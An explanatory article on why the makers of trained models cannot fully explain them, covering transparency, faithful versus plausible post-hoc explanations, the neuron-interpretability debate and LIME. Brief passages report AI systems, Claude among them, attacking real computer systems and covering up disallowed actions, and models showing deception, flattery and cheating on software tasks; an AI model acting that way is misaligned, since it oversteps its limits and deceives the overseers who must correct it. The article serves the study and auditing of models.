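# Dashboards and other tools for explaining AI models their makers do not fully understand

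## What it means to build a model without understanding it

A machine-learning model is a computer program that turns an input, such as a loan application, a chest X-ray or a typed question, into an output, such as a risk score, a diagnosis or a reply. Its makers write a training procedure and run it on many examples to produce the model, rather than writing the rules that connect input to output themselves. A small model can be simple enough for a person to read and follow. The makers of large models, including the language models behind chatbots, often cannot explain why a model gives a particular answer, even though they have a complete copy of the program.

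Software tools now fill part of that gap by producing accounts of how a finished model behaves, such as a bar chart of the facts that raised an applicant's score, a coloured overlay on a scan, or a list of the concepts that seem active inside a chatbot as it writes. Banks, hospitals, software teams and AI laboratories use them. How far people can rely on these accounts depends on what the makers do not understand, which in turn depends on how training works.

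### Training in place of programming

Ordinary software does what it does because someone wrote it that way. *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), an essay by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gives the example of a food-delivery app that lets customers tip the driver because a programmer added that feature. The essay contrasts this with a language model summarising a financial document, where no programmer wrote the summary or chose its words.

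A toy case shows where the behaviour comes from instead. Suppose a model predicts the monthly rent of a flat, in hundreds of dollars, by multiplying the number of rooms by one adjustable number, *w*. (Engineers call such numbers weights, or parameters.) At the start *w* is an arbitrary 1. The first example is a two-room flat that rents for 6, and the model outputs 2, which is 4 too low. The training procedure squares that error, works out by calculus which way the squared error would move if *w* rose a little, and shifts *w* a small distance in the direction that shrinks it:

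$$w_{\text{new}} = w - \eta \cdot 2x\,(wx - y)$$

Here *x* is the number of rooms, *y* the true rent and *η* the size of the step. With *η* at 0.05, *w* rises from 1 to 1.8 and the model's output for that flat rises from 2 to 3.6. A second pass takes *w* to 2.28 and the output to 4.56. If flats in the data rent for about three hundred dollars a room, *w* ends up near 3, a value that anyone can read in the model even though nobody chose it.

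A neural network goes through the same routine with far more weights, billions of them in a large language model. The network consists of neurons, small units that each multiply the numbers they receive from other units by weights, add up the results, and pass a single number on. Training adjusts all the weights together, moving each one only because the move reduced the error. Nobody ever stated a purpose for any individual weight, so a working model can come without a design document.

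The textbook chapter *Explainability* points out that developers often turn to machine learning when they do not know how to solve a problem with fixed rules, as in speech recognition and translation. The lack of a specification is therefore not a sign of carelessness, since a team that could have written one might not have needed to train a model.

### What the makers know, and what they lack

Developers know a good deal about the models they build. They set the basic architecture (the plan of how the units connect), the broad type of data and the training algorithm, as Amodei notes in a footnote. They can also print every weight and measure how often the model is right on examples they held back from training.

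People who build a model without understanding it usually cannot say why a particular input led to a particular output. They also cannot say with confidence what the model will do on inputs unlike those they have tried, because a success rate on test examples is only a guide to cases that resemble the tests. *Explainability* mentions object-detection models that fail to recognise cows or sheep in unusual locations. Someone reading a hand-written rule for spotting cows could see whether it depended on the surroundings, but they could not see this by reading a table of weights.

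Outsiders may lack the same answers for more ordinary reasons. Jenna Burrell, who studies the social side of computing, separated three sources of opacity in *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016). Companies and governments keep some systems secret. Many people lack the technical skill to read code or mathematics. And calculations over a very large number of quantities at once don't match how people reason, in a few steps with a few meaningful concepts.

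COMPAS, a commercial product that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, is opaque because its maker keeps the model private, and probably for other reasons too. *Explainability* describes a long public dispute over racial bias that outsiders have had to conduct without seeing the model. A court could order the maker to disclose it, but a judge would need training or an expert witness to read it. If the model had millions of weights, the expert might not understand it either, and neither might the engineers who built it. Those engineers would have access and technical skill, but the model's calculations could still be too unlike human reasoning for them to follow.

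### Knowing the algorithm, the code and the run

Understanding a program can mean several things. In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, the philosopher Kathleen Creel (2020) focuses on the opacity that skilled makers and users face, rather than opacity caused by secrecy or lack of skill. She distinguishes three things they might know about a program.

Creel distinguishes three kinds of transparency in computational systems. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the high-level logical rules by which the system turns inputs into outputs. It can be missing even without machine learning. Climate models accumulate local fixes that make the program run but have no basis in theory, until nobody can say quite what procedure the whole carries out. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code realises the algorithm. Cosmologists had two standard software packages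 for the same calculation, and only when they compared the results did they find coding errors that the field had not noticed. Run transparency is knowledge of what happened on a particular run, with particular data on a particular machine. Cosmic rays flip bits in the memory of telescopes that hang from balloons, and reading the code does not reveal this. Reading the code also does not reveal the fault in a recidivism tool trained on arrests in a country where the chance of arrest for the same crime differs by race, because the fault is in how the police records came about.

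Creel argues that any of the three can be present without the others. For neural networks, this distinction is more precise than the usual complaint that "nobody understands them." The makers wrote the learning algorithm and understand it. That algorithm produces a second one, which turns inputs into outputs, and the makers cannot state how the second one reaches its results. Publishing the source code and every weight would not explain this.

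On Creel's account, following every multiplication from input to output would not fully explain a model. Creel grants that, for smaller networks, someone with the weights and a picture could trace each neuron's response and arrive at the network's classification. But the trace would not explain why the network got the picture right, how much each neuron contributed, or why another network sorts pictures differently. Creel also discusses a stricter test from the computer scientist Zachary Lipton, on which a model is transparent if a person can step through all the calculations behind a prediction in reasonable time. Large networks fail this test simply because they involve too many calculations. Creel thinks even passing it would not be enough, because following one input reveals only one path through the model, and a program with one easy path and many tangled ones is not transparent. On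 this view, explanations of single predictions are useful but cannot replace an understanding of the model.

That last point matters for most of the tools in commercial use, which explain predictions one at a time.

### What developers say about their own models

The best-known admission is in Amodei's essay, which says that people outside the field are often alarmed to learn that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work", and that they are right to be concerned. People who quote this line tend to leave out the qualification that developers do not know "at a specific or precise level" why a model picks certain words over others, or why a usually accurate model makes a mistake. Amodei compares the work to growing a plant. The gardener chooses the species, water, light and trellis, which determine roughly where the plant grows but not its exact shape.

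Amodei has a stake in the subject. He argues for more spending on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside models, and says openly that Anthropic hopes to gain a commercial advantage from it. Still, it is unusual for a seller to volunteer that it cannot explain how its product works, and Creel, writing from outside the industry five years earlier, described neural networks in much the same way.

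In January 2026, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei called training AI systems to follow instructions "more an art than a science" and listed unwanted behaviours that had emerged, including flattery, laziness, deception and cheating on software tasks. By September, according to the Axios column *Behind the Curtain* by VandeHei and Allen (2026), every leading laboratory had a team working out what its own AI was doing. The column quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads a group at Anthropic that stress-tests its safety methods, as saying that "Alignment auditing is starting to get really hard", referring to checks on whether a model sticks to the aims its developers intended. It also quotes Sam Altman of OpenAI saying that no one fully understands the consequences of AI, but his remark is about effects on the world and doesn't show whether OpenAI understands how its models work.

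In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Jack Lindsey wrote that Anthropic's interpretability team had worked mainly towards "fully understanding the mechanisms" of neural networks, but over the previous year had moved substantially towards research that could help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Part of the reason was a series of incidents in which Claude, Anthropic's model, and other AI systems had attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up actions their developers had disallowed. Anthropic's researchers had every weight and the training records, but they still had to investigate afterwards what had been going on inside the model when it acted.

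In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argues that researchers can now understand most neurons, even in models with trillions of weights. Cammarata thinks the field misread its evidence on polysemantic neurons, which seem to respond to several unrelated things, when it attributed them to superposition. Superposition is the hypothesis that networks store more concepts than they have neurons by letting concepts share them. The essay presents Cammarata's view as a working hypothesis. If it holds up, the makers' ignorance is much easier to remedy than Amodei's essay suggests, but makers who know what the parts respond to would still have to work out how they combined to refuse a particular loan.

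### Two ways to get an explanation

One way to avoid the problem is to use a glassbox model, which is simple enough for a person to read directly. *Explainability* gives the example of a scorecard for predicting re-arrest, which researchers trained on the same data as the commercial tools and found to be similarly accurate. It assigns points for age at release, number of prior arrests and any prior arrest for a misdemeanour, and predicts another arrest if the total passes a threshold.

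A reader can get two sorts of explanation from the card. A global explanation describes the model as a whole, which in this case uses age and arrest history but not race or sex. A local explanation accounts for one output. For example, the card predicts no further arrest for a 26-year-old woman with three prior arrests, one of them for a misdemeanour, because she falls below the threshold. If she were 23, or had 11 prior arrests, it would predict another arrest. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions should rest on models like this one.

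The other response is to keep the complicated model and explain it from outside. A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model's behaviour that a separate method produces after training. *A Human-Centered Agenda for Intelligible Machine Learning* notes that most such methods give local explanations, which each cover a single output. Many score how much each input feature (an item of information about the case, such as income or age) contributed to the output. Some of these use Shapley values, which average a feature's effect over every possible order of adding the features. An explanation dashboard is an interactive screen that gathers explanations, performance figures and examples for a model or part of one.

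A glassbox model is its own explanation. A post-hoc explanation is separate from the model it describes, so it can be wrong. An explanation is faithful if it matches what the model computes, and plausible if a person finds it convincing. It can easily be one without the other. *Explainability* sketches a case in which an analyst fits a simple stand-in model to the outputs of a hidden one, and the stand-in uses sex although the hidden model never did.

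Suppose a hidden model labels defendants high-risk based only on whether they have five or more prior arrests. An analyst who cannot see this rule collects the model's outputs for 50 men and 50 women, of whom 45 men and 5 women have five or more arrests. The analyst tries a simple stand-in, "men are high-risk, women are not", and finds that it matches the model on 90 of the 100 people. The stand-in is short, fits well, and agrees with what many people already believe about men and crime, but it is an entirely false account of what the model computes, because the model doesn't use sex at all.

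The opposite mistake is also possible. If the hidden model had used only sex, the stand-in "five or more arrests" would still have matched it on 90 of these 100 people, and a discriminatory model would have looked acceptable. The analyst's measure of fit is the same in both cases. The analyst could settle the matter here by submitting pairs of records that differ only in sex and checking whether the output changes. This is easy with two input features. With hundreds, many of them correlated, nobody can try every combination, and changing one feature at a time can produce combinations that no real person has.

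Wortman Vaughan and Wallach caution that post-hoc explanations may or may not reflect the model's true behaviour, and that in a sense they are closer to justifications of a prediction than to causal accounts of it. *Explainability* replies, in effect, that people are no better. A judge who assesses a defendant without any tool can rarely report exactly how much each fact counted, and offers a justification afterwards. This is a fair warning against asking too much, and the chapter is surely right that a partial explanation can help with a specific task, such as finding a bug. But neither point makes an unfaithful explanation any safer for someone deciding whether to trust the model on the next case.

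Researchers have studied how often post-hoc explanations are faithful and whether they help the people who use them. The evidence comes from mathematical results about what such methods can and cannot guarantee, tests on models where researchers already know the right answer, experiments with users, surveys and field studies of working teams, and case reports from real models.

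## Measurements of how readable a network's neurons are

People may have trouble following a large network because it has no parts that a person could name, or because of the instruments they have used to study it. If it has no such parts, researchers must translate its activity into some other form before they can study it, and the translation can be unfaithful, like any post-hoc explanation. If it does have them, better instruments may be enough to find them. The neuron is the obvious part to start with, and since 2023 several groups have measured how often a person or another model can say what a given neuron does. Their results range from almost never to about nine times in ten.

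*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes an ideal image classifier in which each neuron fires (gives a strong output) only for one visual property, such as the colour red or a curve facing left. A researcher could list what each neuron detects and then try to work out the network's program from the connections between neurons. Real networks looked much harder to read. In the most famous counterexample, a single neuron in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, responded both to the faces of cats and to the fronts of cars. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic.

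### Three concepts in two neurons

Superposition, in which concepts outnumber neurons and share them, would make polysemantic neurons unavoidable. The geometry is simple enough to work through. Suppose a network has two neurons and must keep track of three concepts: cat, car and tree. Two outputs fix a point on a plane, so the network can give each concept its own direction in that plane, an arrow of length 1. The arrows interfere least when they stand 120 degrees apart:

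$$\text{cat} = (1,\ 0), \qquad \text{car} = (-0.5,\ 0.87), \qquad \text{tree} = (-0.5,\ -0.87)$$

To test for a concept, a later part of the network multiplies each coordinate of the current point by the matching coordinate of that concept's arrow and adds the products. If only the cat is present, the point is (1, 0). The reading for cat is 1, and the readings for car and tree are both −0.5, the cosine of 120 degrees. A later unit that discards negative numbers will register only the cat, so in this case two neurons represent three concepts without error.

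The scheme fails when concepts occur together. If a cat and a car are present, the arrows add up to (0.5, 0.87), and the reading for each is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. A cat at half strength with no car would also give a reading of 0.5 for cat. If all three concepts are present, the arrows cancel to (0, 0) and the network loses all information about them. Superposition therefore helps only when concepts are sparse, meaning that most are absent most of the time. Elhage and colleagues showed that it can arise in training when the useful concepts are sparse. Most concepts in ordinary text meet this condition; few sentences mention Colorado, for example.

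Someone looking at the neurons one by one would see the first output 1 for cats and −0.5 for both cars and trees, and the second output 0.87 for cars and −0.87 for trees. These groupings are accidental, because the network would work equally well if all three arrows were rotated together by any angle, but different concepts would then share each neuron. Cammarata compares the supposed result to a knot that researchers would have to untangle before they could study anything.

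Counting polysemantic neurons does not show whether a network uses superposition, though. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* defines superposition as requiring more concepts than the network's activity has dimensions. Two neurons could hold only two concepts, cat and car, along the diagonals (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). Both neurons would respond to both concepts, but reading one concept would not interfere with reading the other, and turning the axes by 45 degrees would give each concept its own axis.

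### Low scores in 2023

Two measurements from 2023, both recounted by Cammarata, did much to persuade researchers that interpreting neurons was hopeless. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic had neurons from a small one-layer language model scored out of 14 on a rubric. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. In *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by their most generous measure.

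Other studies also found problems with explaining networks through their neurons. DeepMind (2018) deleted neurons from networks, singly and in groups, and measured how much performance fell. The easily interpretable neurons, such as "cat neurons", were no more important than the confusing ones, so researchers could not assume that the interpretable neurons accounted for a network's performance. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compares the most important neurons in AlexNet, another early image network, with its most important principal components. These components are directions, each spread across many neurons, that capture most of the variation in the neurons' joint activity. They gave a more complete account of the network than the neurons did, and people in a user study also found them easier to interpret.

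Much of the field turned from neurons to learned features, usually from sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that re-express a model's activity as a few active items from a long list. That was reasonable if the neurons themselves were hard to read. But each of the 2023 scores depends on the network, the method of description and the rater's patience, and a low score doesn't show which of them was responsible.

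### Cammarata's rereading of the evidence

Cammarata was one of the people most responsible for the old view, which he largely retracts in his October 2026 essay. He started the OpenAI project, and in 2019 he and Chris Olah found the circuit (a group of connected neurons that carry out one step together) that introduced superposition to the field. He also works for a company that sells interpretability, so he has some stake in networks turning out to be readable.

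The retraction starts with the famous examples. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a digest of a report in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now holds that the cat-and-car neuron detects a V shape that cats and cars share. The 2019 circuit had seemed to show a network spreading its representation of a car across unrelated dog neurons, from which later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination. The 2019 circuit was the only one of its kind the pair showed, and he knows of no other published example.

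Retraining experiments provide better evidence. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata made architectural changes like those engineers have since adopted to help deep layers learn, kept the size and training data the same, and found that 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer became easily interpretable. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the small versions covered coarser concepts, with one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger network had several specific ones. This is evidence against the idea that networks combine unrelated concepts in one neuron when they lack capacity, since the small versions should then have been the hardest to interpret.

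That is a proper test of the hypothesis, and the result counted against superposition. But the test used an image classifier, which sorts pictures into a fixed list of categories that language models don't have. Neurons near the classifier's output can therefore match categories that already have names.

For language models, Cammarata relies on a pattern he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron in training comes to detect things related to what it already detects, then things related to those. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only that it detects "iy" and "do it yourself" would call the neuron polysemantic, but someone who had watched it develop would not.

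The example is persuasive, but it also gives some reason for caution. Nobody who knew only that a neuron detected "iy" would have predicted "do it yourself", and with enough ingenuity one can link almost any two things after the fact. An explanation of a neuron's past behavior is most useful when it also helps predict what the neuron will do next.

### Poles, and the choice of threshold

Cammarata's headline figures are for "poles", which need some explanation. Language models are mostly transformers, networks whose layers all read from and add to one shared list of numbers, the residual stream. In many current models each neuron computes two weighted sums of that list, *x*, and multiplies them together, after passing one of them through a gate:

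$$a = \mathrm{SiLU}(g \cdot x)\,(u \cdot x), \qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(z) = \frac{z}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The gate function barely changes a large positive number (5 becomes 4.97) and brings a large negative one close to zero (−5 becomes −0.03). With the gate sum at 5, the neuron's output *a* is about 9.9 if the other sum is 2 and about −9.9 if it is −2. The neuron can therefore fire strongly in either direction, perhaps for different reasons. Its positive and negative outputs are its two poles.

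From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and about 2 to 4% are not yet understood.

Judging poles separately is fair, given how these neurons work, but it makes the network look more readable than it is. The three arrows from earlier are a textbook case of superposition, yet three of the four poles represent a single concept. The second neuron's positive pole means car and its negative pole means tree. The first neuron's positive pole means cat, and only its negative pole mixes two concepts. A real network would have to represent far more concepts than this toy example, so the comparison is loose, but a high share of single-concept poles can't rule out superposition by itself.

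The figures also depend on several other choices, as Cammarata says in a note. One is how weak an output can be and still count. One neuron responds strongly to Donald Trump and weakly to MAGA hats and people connected with him. A neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and steam engines. Another choice is whether to set the cut-off by percentile or as a fraction of the neuron's strongest output. Suppose a neuron's maximum is 10 and one text in a hundred takes it above 1. A rule that keeps the top 1% of texts will include outputs barely above 1, while a rule that keeps outputs over half the maximum will include only those above 5. The two rules could therefore give different counts of the neuron's jobs.

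The tools can also make a neuron look less readable than it is. The *Titanic* neuron seemed to have unrelated jobs until Cammarata noticed that in those cases it was often detecting that the next word was "boat". The tool could not register this because it considered only earlier text. In the sets of neurons he has examined more closely, counting strong outputs, he estimates that closer to 97% are not arbitrary mixtures, though the samples are small. He left a single number in the essay partly because early reviewers felt lost without one, and he asks readers to treat it as a rough guide.

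Findings conflict on how much a neuron's weak outputs matter. Oikarinen and Weng found in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* that the highest range of a neuron's outputs accounts for only a very small percentage of its causal effect, and that the inputs behind lower outputs are often very different from the top ones and hard to predict from them. If that holds for language models in general, an audit of only strong outputs misses most of each neuron's effect.

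### Tests that a description could fail

Cammarata's colleagues Tigges, Kowal and others (2026) took up this question in a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a component called the router sends each token (a word or piece of a word) to a few of many small groups of neurons, called experts. The paper describes three ways neurons could have turned out to be useless as units of study, and tests each one.

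Weak outputs seem to matter little even in large numbers. When the researchers set the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' outputs to zero at each step, the model's loss, a measure of how far off its predictions are, rose by 2.9%. For a model whose loss is 2 in the usual logarithmic units, that is a rise to 2.058, which lowers the probability it gives to the word that actually comes next by about 6% on a typical token. The paper reports that neurons have most of their effect when their outputs are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. This seems to contradict Oikarinen and Weng, though perhaps not completely, since a "highest range" can be much narrower than the top and bottom 3%.

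The researchers also checked whether neurons had too many roles to list. For each neuron, they traced which earlier neurons drove it and which later ones used its output, then grouped the results into "modes". Most neurons had either one mode or one that greatly outweighed the rest. A neuron for Colorado, for example, had a rare second mode for tornadoes. This method is useful because it tests whether the network uses a neuron in the same way each time, rather than whether the texts that activate it look alike to a person.

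Finally, the neurons could be described well enough to predict their behavior. AI agents ran experiments on each neuron and wrote a short description, which the researchers gave to a separate judge model. Using the description, the judge was 95% accurate at telling random text from passages that made the neuron fire. Using token-by-token predictions in place of the neuron's real output reversed 73% of the reversible damage from removing the neuron. The descriptions could also be used to write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

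These tests partly address the worry about after-the-fact stories, because a wrong description would fail them. The 95% is less impressive than it sounds, because random text is an easy contrast. "American states" would probably pass as a description of the Colorado neuron unless the test included a passage about Utah. The 73% applies to strong outputs. Tigges and colleagues say that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, and that whether a neuron gets that label can depend on what counts as a single concept.

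The choice of texts also matters. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that people want to understand models largely to foresee bad behaviour in unfamiliar situations, and asks for tests on gibberish, patterns the model must pick up within a single prompt, system prompts, and attempts to break a model's safeguards. testingthewaters also suggests that an explanation of what a model will do should be more informative than reading the prompt. A description that works on ordinary web text may not meet that standard.

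### Larger models use a smaller share of their neurons and a larger number

The companion paper's sparsity result came from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion weights. Seventeen were dense (with no experts or router) and six were mixtures of experts. The method measures how many neurons a model must keep on each token for its loss to rise by no more than the same 2.9%.

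In all four dense families, the share of neurons needed falls as models grow. In Gemma 3, Google's family of open models, it falls from 37.9% in the smallest version to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest version has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rises about twentyfold.

| Dense family | Sizes compared (weights) | Neurons needed per token | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
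| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

The falling share in this table fits the idea that neurons specialise as a network gets more room. But a person who wants an explanation needs the absolute number to be small, and nobody can read 286,000 labelled neurons for one token. Keeping every prediction almost intact is a demanding standard, however, and far fewer neurons may be enough to explain one particular choice of word.

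The same study corrects the companion paper's figure. Tigges and colleagues did not include one "shared" expert that is always on in their model. With that expert included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under their rule. If all the neurons are ranked together, the model needs only 12%.

inneratom-ai also raises a doubt about expert neurons in particular. They look unusually selective, but only on the tokens that the router sends them, and a neuron that sees nothing but recipes will naturally look like a cooking neuron. In two mixture-of-experts models, an ordinary clustering method that sorted the tokens in place of the router made neurons look almost as selective. Much of the apparent cleanness there came from the sorting. Nobody has yet run this check on the model Goodfire used, where a token's identity has much less influence on which expert receives it.

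The study counts how many neurons a model needs. Despite its title, it doesn't test Cammarata's 90% figure, because it doesn't measure whether those neurons make sense. inneratom-ai plans to examine that next.

### What a neuron writes

Nearly all of the older work was about what makes a neuron fire. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme dated 23 November, Shone and Dunlap (2026) also examine what the neuron does when it fires. A neuron multiplies its output *a* by a single list of numbers *w* and adds the result to the residual stream. Because *w* never changes after training, one can look at what it pushes the model towards. Shone and Dunlap did so with the J-lens, a tool that translates a direction inside the model into words. They then checked their readings by switching neurons off or moving the neurons' outputs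 to other layers.

One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, fires on a question about a password-cracking tool and on a question about the author of the fourth Gospel. It looks polysemantic if judged by its inputs, but its only effect on the output is to add "John". The tool is John the Ripper, and the Gospel is John's. The automated description of when the neuron fires doesn't mention John, so a low score for that description would have reflected the method as much as the neuron.

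Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also examined two other old objections. One was that a network might represent a concept differently from layer to layer, making it hard to relate neurons to each other. They found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. The other was that networks spread facts over many neurons. This is true, since making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. But these neurons generally stand for concepts related to the fact, so a researcher can still read how the model recalls it.

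The 1% counts neurons whose output combines two unrelated concepts, so it isn't the rate of polysemantic neurons in the older sense. The John neuron isn't counted, although a hacker's tool and an evangelist share only a name. The label "John" is enough to tell which word the model is about to produce, but one also has to look at the inputs to know what the model is dealing with.

The approach has some practical support. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, selected neurons by what makes them fire and what they write, with no further training, and tested them as detectors of harmful text. These neurons generally did better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Using neurons' output directions to steer a model's behaviour worked about as well as trained methods.

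They also compared each neuron in a further-trained model with its counterpart in the original, which helped an auditor find behaviours that someone had deliberately hidden in the further-trained model. The comparison also helped show that most of the "unlearning" methods they tested, which are meant to remove hazardous knowledge from a model, appear to hide it instead. These results suggest that many neurons are clean enough to use, though they don't require every neuron to be clean.

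### Superposition in the channel between neurons

Even if most neurons have describable functions, superposition may still exist elsewhere in the network. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects it in the residual stream rather than in the neurons, at least in well-trained networks that are short of capacity. (A network with spare capacity would not need to compress anything.) The pressure to compress is much greater in the stream, which in a large model holds a few thousand numbers at each token, while more than a million neurons can write to it.

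Linsefors also argues that superposition in both places would produce too much interference, like the −0.5 readings in the three-arrow example, and that the network would probably lose more by adding machinery to correct the errors than it gained from the superposition. Further evidence comes from a Goodfire method that breaks a network's weights into separately useful pieces. It found fewer live pieces in these layers than there are neurons, whereas one would expect more if the neurons were storing extra concepts in superposition. Linsefors presents this conclusion as a current belief.

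Moving superposition into the stream would make individual neurons readable, but the connections between them would be hard to interpret. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) explain why in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. The effect of one part of a network on another depends on how much the direction the first part writes overlaps with the direction the second part reads. In the three-arrow example, a neuron that writes "cat" always shifts the reading for "car" by −0.5, whether or not cats and cars are related in the data. Someone reading the weights would find a sizeable connection and might mistake it for part of the program.

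Turner and colleagues call such connections interference weights if they are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. Anthropic's researchers had earlier noticed that many connections between learned features in Claude 3.5 Haiku went unused over millions of tokens, because the two features they joined were never active together. Turner's team trains a small one-layer transformer and scores each connection by how much it affects the output and whether that effect helps. They hope to remove the interference and leave a sparser network containing only the weights it learned for a purpose, but so far they have worked only on this small model.

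### Why a label for every neuron would not be enough

Cammarata's 26,000-word essay on neurons drew both praise and criticism. Landymore (2026), in *Explosive Document Claims That AI Is Not What We Think*, reports praise from Sam Altman of OpenAI and from a researcher there who called it a "major moment in scientific history". According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch and thinks it makes none of the underlying problems easier. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind finds the work interesting but does not think it changes the big picture significantly, and IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026) reports his objection that the claim stretches the word "readable" too far. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings,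 and complained that the essay gives the public an unrealistic idea of the field.

Potts's complaint is weaker now than it was in October, because the companion paper and the Anthropic study have both supported the hunch with measurements. Those measurements don't answer Hilton's complaint, because people could understand 90% of the poles in a network and still understand less than 0.01% of its workings. The 90% is a share of the network's parts. Its workings also include how those parts affect each other, and there are far more of these interactions than parts. The largest Gemma 3 model has about 1.3 million neurons, which make nearly 900 billion pairs and even more groups of three or more.

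The labels on a network's neurons can all be correct and still leave out how the network reaches its decisions. For example, a network for loan applications might have three neurons. The first outputs 1 if the applicant has missed a payment, and the second outputs 1 if the applicant has moved house in the past year. The third adds the two outputs and refuses the loan if the total reaches a threshold. If the threshold is 1, the network refuses anyone who has missed a payment or moved, and if it is 2, the network refuses only people who have done both. The labels "missed payment", "moved house" and "refusal" are correct in either version, but an applicant who has missed a payment and not moved is refused in the first and approved in the second.

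In this example, anyone could also read the threshold directly and would need nothing more. In a large model, the same information is spread across billions of weights, some of them interference, and the neurons that matter change from one token to the next. Creel's point about single runs also applies, because tracing one refusal through the labelled parts would explain that refusal but perhaps little about the next applicant.

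Clean neurons would still make the tracing easier. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons are as sparse a set of building blocks as the features learned by sparse autoencoders, and developed a method for tracing which neurons caused a given output. Learned features come from a second network, so circuits made of them contain a layer of approximation that circuits made of the model's own neurons avoid. If Cammarata is right, researchers can drop that layer and remove one source of unfaithful explanations.

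When pressed, he doesn't claim much more than that. According to *Media Monitor*, he accepts that some people have taken his claims too far, that the news is not a full solution, and that it is still an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) studied steering vectors, which are lists of numbers added to a model's internal activity to push it towards some behaviour. He trained two vectors that each steered a language model well towards a different task. Added together, they steered it towards a third task unrelated to either. A single vector could also steer the model towards four different tasks, depending only on how strongly he applied it. Hewitt had to search for these vectors by training, so they show what can happen inside a common language model, not how often it happens in normal use. But someone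 who had correctly labelled each vector by what it did alone would have wrongly predicted what the two did together.

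## Dashboards and tools that explain a prediction by its inputs

The tools in everyday use mostly explain a prediction by changing the model's inputs, running it again, and showing the differences in its output as a bar, a curve or a colour. They do this without examining the inside of the model. Tracing a single refusal through a network's neurons is still research work.

A model small enough to check by eye helps in judging them. Suppose a bank's model gives each applicant a score between 0 and 1 for how likely they are to repay, and the bank lends at 0.55 or above. The baseline is a reference applicant with an ordinary income and no other debt. Changing only those two facts gives four scores:

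| | No existing loan | Existing loan |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary income | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| High income | 0.50 | 0.60 |

An existing loan lowers the score of an applicant with an ordinary income, perhaps because it is a burden, and raises the score of a high earner, perhaps because it is a record of repayment. The applicant whose score we want to explain has a high income and an existing loan, scores 0.60, and is approved.

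### LIME fits a simple model near one case

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which works with any classifier that an analyst can run. LIME starts by describing the case as a list of items that it can switch off, such as the words in an email or patches of similar pixels in a photograph. It switches off random selections of them, deleting the words or greying out the patches, and records the model's output for each altered version. Then it fits a weighted sum of the items to those outputs, giving more weight to versions that are closer to the original:

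$$\text{minimise} \quad \sum_{z} e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z)\bigr)^2$$

Here *x* is the case being explained, *z* an altered version of it, *f* the model, *g* the simpler model that approximates *f*, *D* the distance between *x* and *z*, and *σ* a width that someone must choose. Limiting the number of items keeps the result short. The tool displays the coefficients of *g* as bars.

For the loan applicant, suppose LIME samples all four combinations equally often, and the width is set so that each switched-off item divides a version's weight by four. The best fit is then about 0.17, plus 0.36 for high income and 0.06 for the existing loan, for a total of 0.59, close to the true 0.60. With a very large width, all four versions would count equally and the loan's coefficient would be 0. With a very small width, the coefficient would approach 0.10. The length of the loan's bar therefore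 depends on the width, a setting unrelated to the bank or the applicant.

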